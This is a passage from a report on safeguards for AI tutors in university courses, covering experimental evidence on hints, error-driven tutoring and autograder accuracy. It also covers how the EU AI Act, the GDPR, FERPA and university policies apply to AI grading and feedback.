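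A rule that students must attempt a problem before seeing the explanation is easy to program but also easy to evade, because a student can type "5" and ask for the explanation. The software then has to assess whether the attempt was serious, and it can get that wrong.

Graded hints let a tutor increase its help in steps. For the invented program that starts its search for the largest number at 0, a first hint might ask the student to try a list of negative numbers. A second might explain that the starting value must be a possible answer, and a third might point to the line that sets it. *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education* (2026) describes software that chooses between similar levels. In 136 test cases, it gave a prompt for self-checking in 31, a hint about the concept in 80 and a hint about the location in 25.

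A filter in the same system found exact code matches in 16 of 544 messages (2.9%). Exact matching is fast but misses solutions that the model has reworded or described line by line.

Rules about how much help to give can interfere with one another. *EduWild* (2026) added a layer of checks to ten teacher-made chatbots and had US college students play the role of the intended users for a few minutes. Over-scaffolding, or guiding students more than they need, fell from 17.5% to 0.8%, and circular conversations fell from 17.8% to 2.8%. But the instructions that reduced excessive questioning also seemed to make the chatbots give away answers sooner.

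Hints that leave out the fix needn't slow students down. In the first Aalto trial, hints that only described a fault saved about as much time as hints that also included the fix. But students whose tutor withholds answers can still get them from other tools, such as ChatGPT, which many Toronto students used despite a ban.

### Tutoring that starts from the student's mistake

Many tutors wait for students to ask for help. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested one that steps in after every wrong answer and keeps the student working on the problem. They recruited 400 adults online who couldn't set up a simple equation for the length of a fence. In one practice problem, a rectangular yard measures x by y and has a 10-foot gate in one side that needs no fencing. With 500 feet of fencing, the equation is:

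2x + 2y − 10 = 500

One participant wrote the incorrect equation x + 2y = 500. The tutor first asked for the perimeter of a yard with no gate, and the participant gave 2x + 2y. When the tutor asked how the gate changed this, the participant removed a whole side. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant wrote the correct equation.

Everyone attempted three practice problems, and random assignment decided what they saw after each attempt:

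| After each attempt | Average time on practice | Score on harder versions of the same problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 6.8 min | 41% |
| Answer and a standard explanation | 6.8 min | 48% |
| As above, plus an AI explanation of the person's own error | 7.3 min | 42% |
| Questions from an AI tutor | 13.3 min | 54% |

The tutor led participants to a correct answer after 64% of their errors. On the test, which everyone took straight after the session, the tutor group scored 0.24 SD higher than the two explanation groups combined. The researchers had predicted no benefit, so their hopes are less likely to have biased the result. However, the difference is barely statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.48 SD. The six-point gap between the tutor group and the standard explanation group alone could easily be due to chance.

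The group that used the tutor did no better on a problem that combined several skills, or on one like the entry question. They also practiced for about six minutes longer, enough time for the other groups to do two or three more problems. Asher and colleagues accept that extra practice might have worked just as well. They expect their tutor would still be the better choice for people with large gaps in their knowledge, but have not tested this.

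The model cost about 12 cents per person for three problems. At that rate, 30 such problems for each of 300 students would cost about $360, so the time students spend matters more than the money.

### Whether withholding answers adds any learning

Withholding answers may only prevent a harm that the AI would otherwise cause. In the Turkish school experiment, students who used the hint-giving chatbot avoided the losses seen with the open chatbot, but they did no better in the exam than students with textbooks and notes.

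Asher and colleagues cite another school trial with a similar result. Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools that used Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, for two years. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, about as much as students gain from Khan Academy's exercises without AI.

Asher and colleagues reply that these tutors helped only when students asked. Students used Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. Their own tutor intervened after every error and did better than written explanations. This is the best reply available, but it depends on one short experiment in which the tutor's group also practised for longer.

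Preventing harm is valuable if students switch from an open chatbot to the safer tutor. But if they use the tutor in class and ChatGPT at home, the university has paid for a tutor that removes little of the harm.

The evidence supports withholding answers to protect students who would otherwise copy them, but it does not show that withholding alone helps students learn. To help them learn, the tutor probably has to do something more, such as getting them to make another serious attempt or, as in the Taipei trial, choosing a better next problem.

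### Exams, participation and appeals

An exam without AI can show that students have relied on a tutor too much, although it can't prevent them from doing so. In the C programming experiment, marking only the programs would have favoured the ChatGPT users, who remembered less. A final exam comes too late for students to change how they study, so a short supervised quiz in the third or fourth week would be a more useful safeguard, though it takes up class time and has to be marked.

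The prospect of an exam might also discourage copying, because students know they will have to work without help. The evidence for this is indirect, since the trials used secure exams to measure learning, not to test whether exams change behaviour.

Falling participation can give an earlier warning. Maryland's course platform already recorded the lower participation in sections with the AI assistant. For example, if 85% of students usually submit the fourth weekly quiz and only 65% do this year, an instructor can ask why while most of the term remains.

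Instructors can't tell from the figures alone why participation has dropped. It often drops as a term goes on, so they should compare each week with the same week in earlier years or in sections without the tutor. They should also include students who never open the tutor, since Maryland's grades reportedly fell among those students too. Monitoring takes little effort, but it only helps if someone contacts the students who have stopped taking part.

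Letting students contest feedback, for example with a button that sends a comment to a teaching assistant, mainly helps when the tutor rejects a correct answer. In Munich, GPT-4 rejected students' answers in euros because the solution used cents, an error the students could easily have pointed out. Students have little reason to contest feedback that accepts a wrong answer, and most don't know that the answer is wrong. Learners left most of the statistics chatbot's errors unreported even when they were offered a bonus for correct reports.

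Staff therefore need to check some accepted work as well. With the Illinois autograder's error rates, about one accepted answer in ten was wrong in a class that got 60% of its answers right. A teaching assistant who read 20 accepted answers at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

Checking a sample of autograded answers takes much less time than reading them all, and it shows the instructor whether the autograder is too lenient. It doesn't help students whose answers fall outside the sample unless the instructor then changes the autograder and marks the work again.

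### Evidence for each safeguard

| Safeguard | Target | Best evidence | From a technical university course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course grounding | advice that doesn't fit the course | complaints about outdated hints at Aalto, with no test of the remedy | yes, but indirect |
| Checking hints with a simulated student | wrong or unclear hints | about 95% of released hints were good (Phung and colleagues) | no, a test on existing programs |
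| Circuit simulator | wrong solutions | correct solutions rose from 79.5% to 97.6% (Chen and colleagues) | university-level problems, but no students |
| Rules learned from instructors' edits | feedback that breaks the instructor's rules | 91% of rules met, compared with 57% (Tang and colleagues) | university exercises, but no students received the feedback |
| Human approval of each message | errors and poor teaching | results at least as good as with teachers alone, but no unsupervised group (LearnLM Team and Eedi) | no, school mathematics |
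| Shorter or less certain replies | undetected errors | better detection of some errors, mixed effects on learning (Li and colleagues) | no, a separate STEM study |
| Warning that the tutor can err | too much trust | more hint requests, no learning results (Nagashima and colleagues) | no, school mathematics |
| Basics before chatbot | errors that beginners can't spot | larger drops among learners who knew less, but no test of delay | no, an online statistics study |
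| Attempt before help | skipped practice | higher score on the first test, none on new circuits (Luo and colleagues) | no, a short experiment on basic circuits |
| Hints instead of answers | copied solutions | avoided the open chatbot's exam losses, with no gain over textbooks (Bastani and colleagues) | no, school mathematics |
| Tutoring after each mistake | unresolved errors | +0.24 SD on practised skills, in nearly twice the time (Asher and colleagues) | no, adults recruited online |
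| Tests without AI | hidden gaps in learning | better programs but lower quiz scores with ChatGPT (Bergh and colleagues) | computing students, but in a short experiment |
| Monitoring participation | students who stop taking part | a fall of 0.90 SD at Maryland, with no test of monitoring | partly, since the trial covered many subjects |
| Contesting feedback | wrongly rejected answers | indirect, and learners reported only about 15% of a chatbot's errors | no, an online statistics study |

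## Laws and university rules for AI tutors

Lecturers can choose most safeguards themselves, but the law imposes a few. From December 2027, an autograder whose marks count will have to meet EU requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. The requirements are much lighter for an AI tutor that only explains lecture notes. The main one is to make clear to students that they are talking to an AI.

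### The EU's high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to what they are for. Its strictest rules, short of a ban, apply to uses it classes as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text, which lists four such uses in education, at all levels:

- deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
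- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can enter
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, the reason is that such systems can shape a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living.

High-risk systems are legal but carry extra duties. These include human oversight, quality management and risk assessment, according to the Technical University of Denmark's summary, *EU Legislation*. Public bodies must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using such a system. So must private organisations that provide public services, which can include education, according to the European Commission's *Recital 96*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15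 January 2027.

Most of the technical duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. A university that builds its own autograder is therefore a provider as well as a user. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation can also become the provider by using a general-purpose AI system for a high-risk purpose that its maker did not intend. If a lecturer in the EU used a coding agent to grade midterm exams, as AlGhamdi did in Saudi Arabia, the university might have to take on the provider's duties.

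These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). One reason was a lack of technical standards for providers to follow. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). FRA (2025), the EU's agency for fundamental rights, had urged organisations to start preparing whether or not the rules were delayed. That is sensible for a university choosing an autograder now, which will probably still be using it when the duties begin.

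### Exceptions

A system with one of the listed uses can escape the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. It must also do one of four limited jobs. The European Commission gives examples for education:

| Exception | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | averaging marks that students have already received |
| Improving finished human work | checking a lecturer's exam paper for ambiguous wording |
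| Detecting patterns in past decisions | flagging a sudden change in a lecturer's marking for a person to investigate |
| Preparing for an assessment | suggesting questions a teacher could use to judge whether a student is ready for a course |

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or behaviour. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission expects systems with the listed educational uses to do this often. An autograder that evaluates each student's work is therefore unlikely to qualify for an exception. A provider that relies on an exception has to document its reasoning and register the system.

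### The ban on emotion recognition

The EU AI Act has banned emotion recognition in education since February 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*), so an AI tutor may not judge from a webcam whether a student is bored, or from their voice whether they are frustrated.

The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. An AI tutor may therefore infer frustration from a message such as "I give up, this is hopeless". Detecting tiredness is also allowed, because the Act does not count it as an emotion. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes, but they do not cover general monitoring for stress or burnout. It is less clear whether the ban covers a system that detects emotions only as a side function, such as one that mainly watches for cheating.

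### Three tools under the Act

| Tool | Likely classification | How clear it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that explains lecture notes | not high-risk, but students must know it is an AI | clear |
| Ungraded hints on code | not high-risk | fairly clear, unless the tool also steers students' learning or informs grades |
| AI autograder whose marks count | high-risk | clear |

The chatbot explains lecture notes, which is not one of the four listed uses. The European Commission gives a similar example of a university chatbot that answers applicants' questions about admission. That chatbot is not high-risk because it does not influence who gets in. The duty to tell users that they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A label at the top of the chat window would normally be enough.

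The hint tool has to judge a student's code to write a hint, which could count as evaluating learning outcomes. The European Commission's test is whether the evaluation contributes to a grade or qualification. Feedback that only helps students improve falls outside the high-risk category, even if the tool personalises it.

This reading is harder to defend for tools that decide what a student does next. The Act lists using learning outcomes to steer learning as high-risk, and choosing each student's next problem by algorithm, as in the Taipei trial, looks very much like that. Yet the guidelines place systems that adjust the difficulty of course material outside the category. They also exclude learning analytics, software that tracks students' progress for their teachers, whereas Utrecht University's *High-risk AI* gives AI learning analytics as an example of a high-risk system. The guidelines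 are a draft, and even a final version would not bind the courts, so a university that adopts an adaptive tutor should not treat the question as settled.

A hint tool can also become high-risk because of how staff use its output. In an example from the European Commission, a learning assistant reports on students' strengths and weaknesses after each unit, and it is high-risk because teachers use the reports when deciding on grades. A programming tutor could become high-risk in the same way if a lecturer gave students marks for needing few hints.

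Under the EU AI Act, AI systems that grade exams, quizzes or assignments are high-risk if the marks count towards a final result. This includes systems that only propose a mark, because the European Commission says that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. A lecturer who approves every mark provides the oversight that the Act requires, but the system is still high-risk.

Splitting the work between several models doesn't avoid the rules either, since the guidelines treat parts that jointly influence a decision as one system. In the circuit homework pipeline, transcription alone might qualify as a narrow procedural task. But if the marks counted, the transcribing and grading models would probably form one high-risk system.

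The Act doesn't cover some autograders because they are not AI systems. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* page. A script that runs an instructor's fixed tests and adds up the passes probably doesn't meet this definition. The Illinois autograder probably does, because it learned from hand-graded answers.

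### Student data

When a student asks an AI tutor about failing code, the university may send the code, the chat history and sometimes the student's marks to an outside company. The main US law on such data is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which applies to institutions that receive federal education funding. It protects records that are directly related to a student and maintained by the university or someone acting for it. These records include graded code and probably saved chats linked to a student's account.

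A university normally needs the student's written consent to disclose these records. An exception lets it treat a contractor as a "school official" if the contractor does work that staff would otherwise do. The university must directly control how the contractor uses and keeps the records, and the contractor may not use them for other purposes. A company could therefore receive students' code in order to write hints, but training its general models on identifiable student work would probably go beyond the exception.

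The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, that written exam answers and an examiner's comments on them can be personal data. The same reasoning should apply to a student's code and an AI's feedback on it. Replacing names with numbers reduces the risk to students, but the data remain personal for a university that can match the numbers to students.

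Under the GDPR, the university needs a legal basis for using students' data and must tell students what it does with them. If an outside company handles the data for the university, their contract must limit the company to the university's instructions and require it to keep the data secure and to delete or return them when the service ends. Sending data outside the European Economic Area requires further legal protection, such as standard contractual clauses. If the processing is likely to pose a high risk to students, the university must assess that risk before it starts. Chats need particular care because a student who asks for more time on an assignment may mention an illness, and health data have stronger protection.

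Running the model locally avoids some of these problems. Delaware's thermodynamics assistant sends nothing to an outside company, and Utrecht University is launching its own AI chat service that emphasizes privacy. But chats with a local model still count as personal data, so the university has to protect them and decide how long to keep them.

None of these contracts covers a student who pastes homework into a personal ChatGPT account. A lecturer who does the same with a named student's work is in a worse position, because the university has disclosed that student's data without a contract.

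### University rules on AI grading and feedback

Some universities are stricter than the AI Act. The Act permits automatic grading if the system meets the high-risk requirements, but Utrecht University's *AI and assessments* forbids it. At the University of Twente, a Dutch technical university, *What is the essential advice for UT teachers on AI and assessment?* also forbids it but lets AI help teachers grade faster in specified cases. For ungraded work, Twente lets AI contribute to feedback but not replace teachers' feedback. An AI hint after each failed test would fit this rule if students also got feedback from a teacher.

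**Human review.** The University of Groningen's *UG basic rules for the use of AI in teaching* gives lecturers final responsibility for assessing students. Such a rule lets students hold a lecturer responsible, but it doesn't ensure that the lecturer reads their work. A university could strengthen the rule by having lecturers mark a sample of the work before they see the AI's marks.

The EU's AI Act sets minimum disclosure rules. Besides requiring that chatbots be identified as AI, it requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Universities would therefore have to tell students when an AI has helped grade their exams.

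**Appeal.** The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects them. If a decision is fully automatic and has legal or similarly serious effects, the GDPR generally lets people ask for human review and contest the result. Failing a final exam may well be serious enough, but one mark on a weekly exercise probably isn't. In the United States, FERPA lets students ask for corrections to inaccurate records, such as a wrongly entered mark. It does not let them challenge the judgement behind a grade, so they have to use the university's own appeal process for that.

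Utrecht University's *Prohibited AI* requires at least a risk assessment before the university permits an AI tool. Only trained compliance or governance officers, not lecturers or students, may decide whether a tool is prohibited or high-risk. The page also requires a risk assessment for algorithms that could harm education. That could include a tutor that does students' work for them, but assessing the risk doesn't show that students learn.

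Official guidance outside the EU is less specific. UNESCO's *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* (2023), which covers universities as well as schools, advises institutions to monitor how reliance on AI affects abilities such as critical thinking. In a July 2025 letter that mainly concerns schools, the US Department of Education told its grant recipients that they could spend the money on AI tutoring if they followed existing laws, including privacy laws.

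### Requiring proof that students learn

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR requires a university to show that an AI tutor helps students learn. Student data must be secure and high-risk systems must be accurate, but most tutors fall outside the high-risk category. A tutor that immediately gave every student a correct solution could leave them knowing less and still satisfy the law, as long as it protected their data and identified itself as an AI.

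The case for requiring proof is that harm may otherwise go unnoticed, because student surveys and homework marks can look good while students learn less. Students may also be unable to avoid a tool that is part of every assignment. Maryland's trial came before the planned university-wide launch, so the disappointing result gave the university a reason to reconsider.

On the other side, convincing proof takes more students than most courses have. Suppose a tutor really does raise exam scores by 0.2 SD, and a course randomly assigns 300 students to work with or without it. The trial would have only about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant gain. For an 80% chance, it would need about 800 students:

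students per group ≈ 16 / (SD effect)² = 16 / 0.2² = 400

By the time the results are published, the university may have replaced the model. Universities also don't demand such proof for new textbooks or lecture formats. And if a university withholds a tutor until it has proof, many students will use an ordinary chatbot in the meantime, without hints designed for the course or a contract to protect their data.

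The objections are strongest against requiring proof for small pilots. A lecturer trying a hint tool in one course could reasonably start with accuracy checks, a privacy contract and a supervised quiz. A university planning to use a tutor in every course has enough students to test it properly. It could introduce the tutor in randomly chosen courses first and compare exam results, as the 19-university trial did. It would also have to repeat some of the checks after changing the model.
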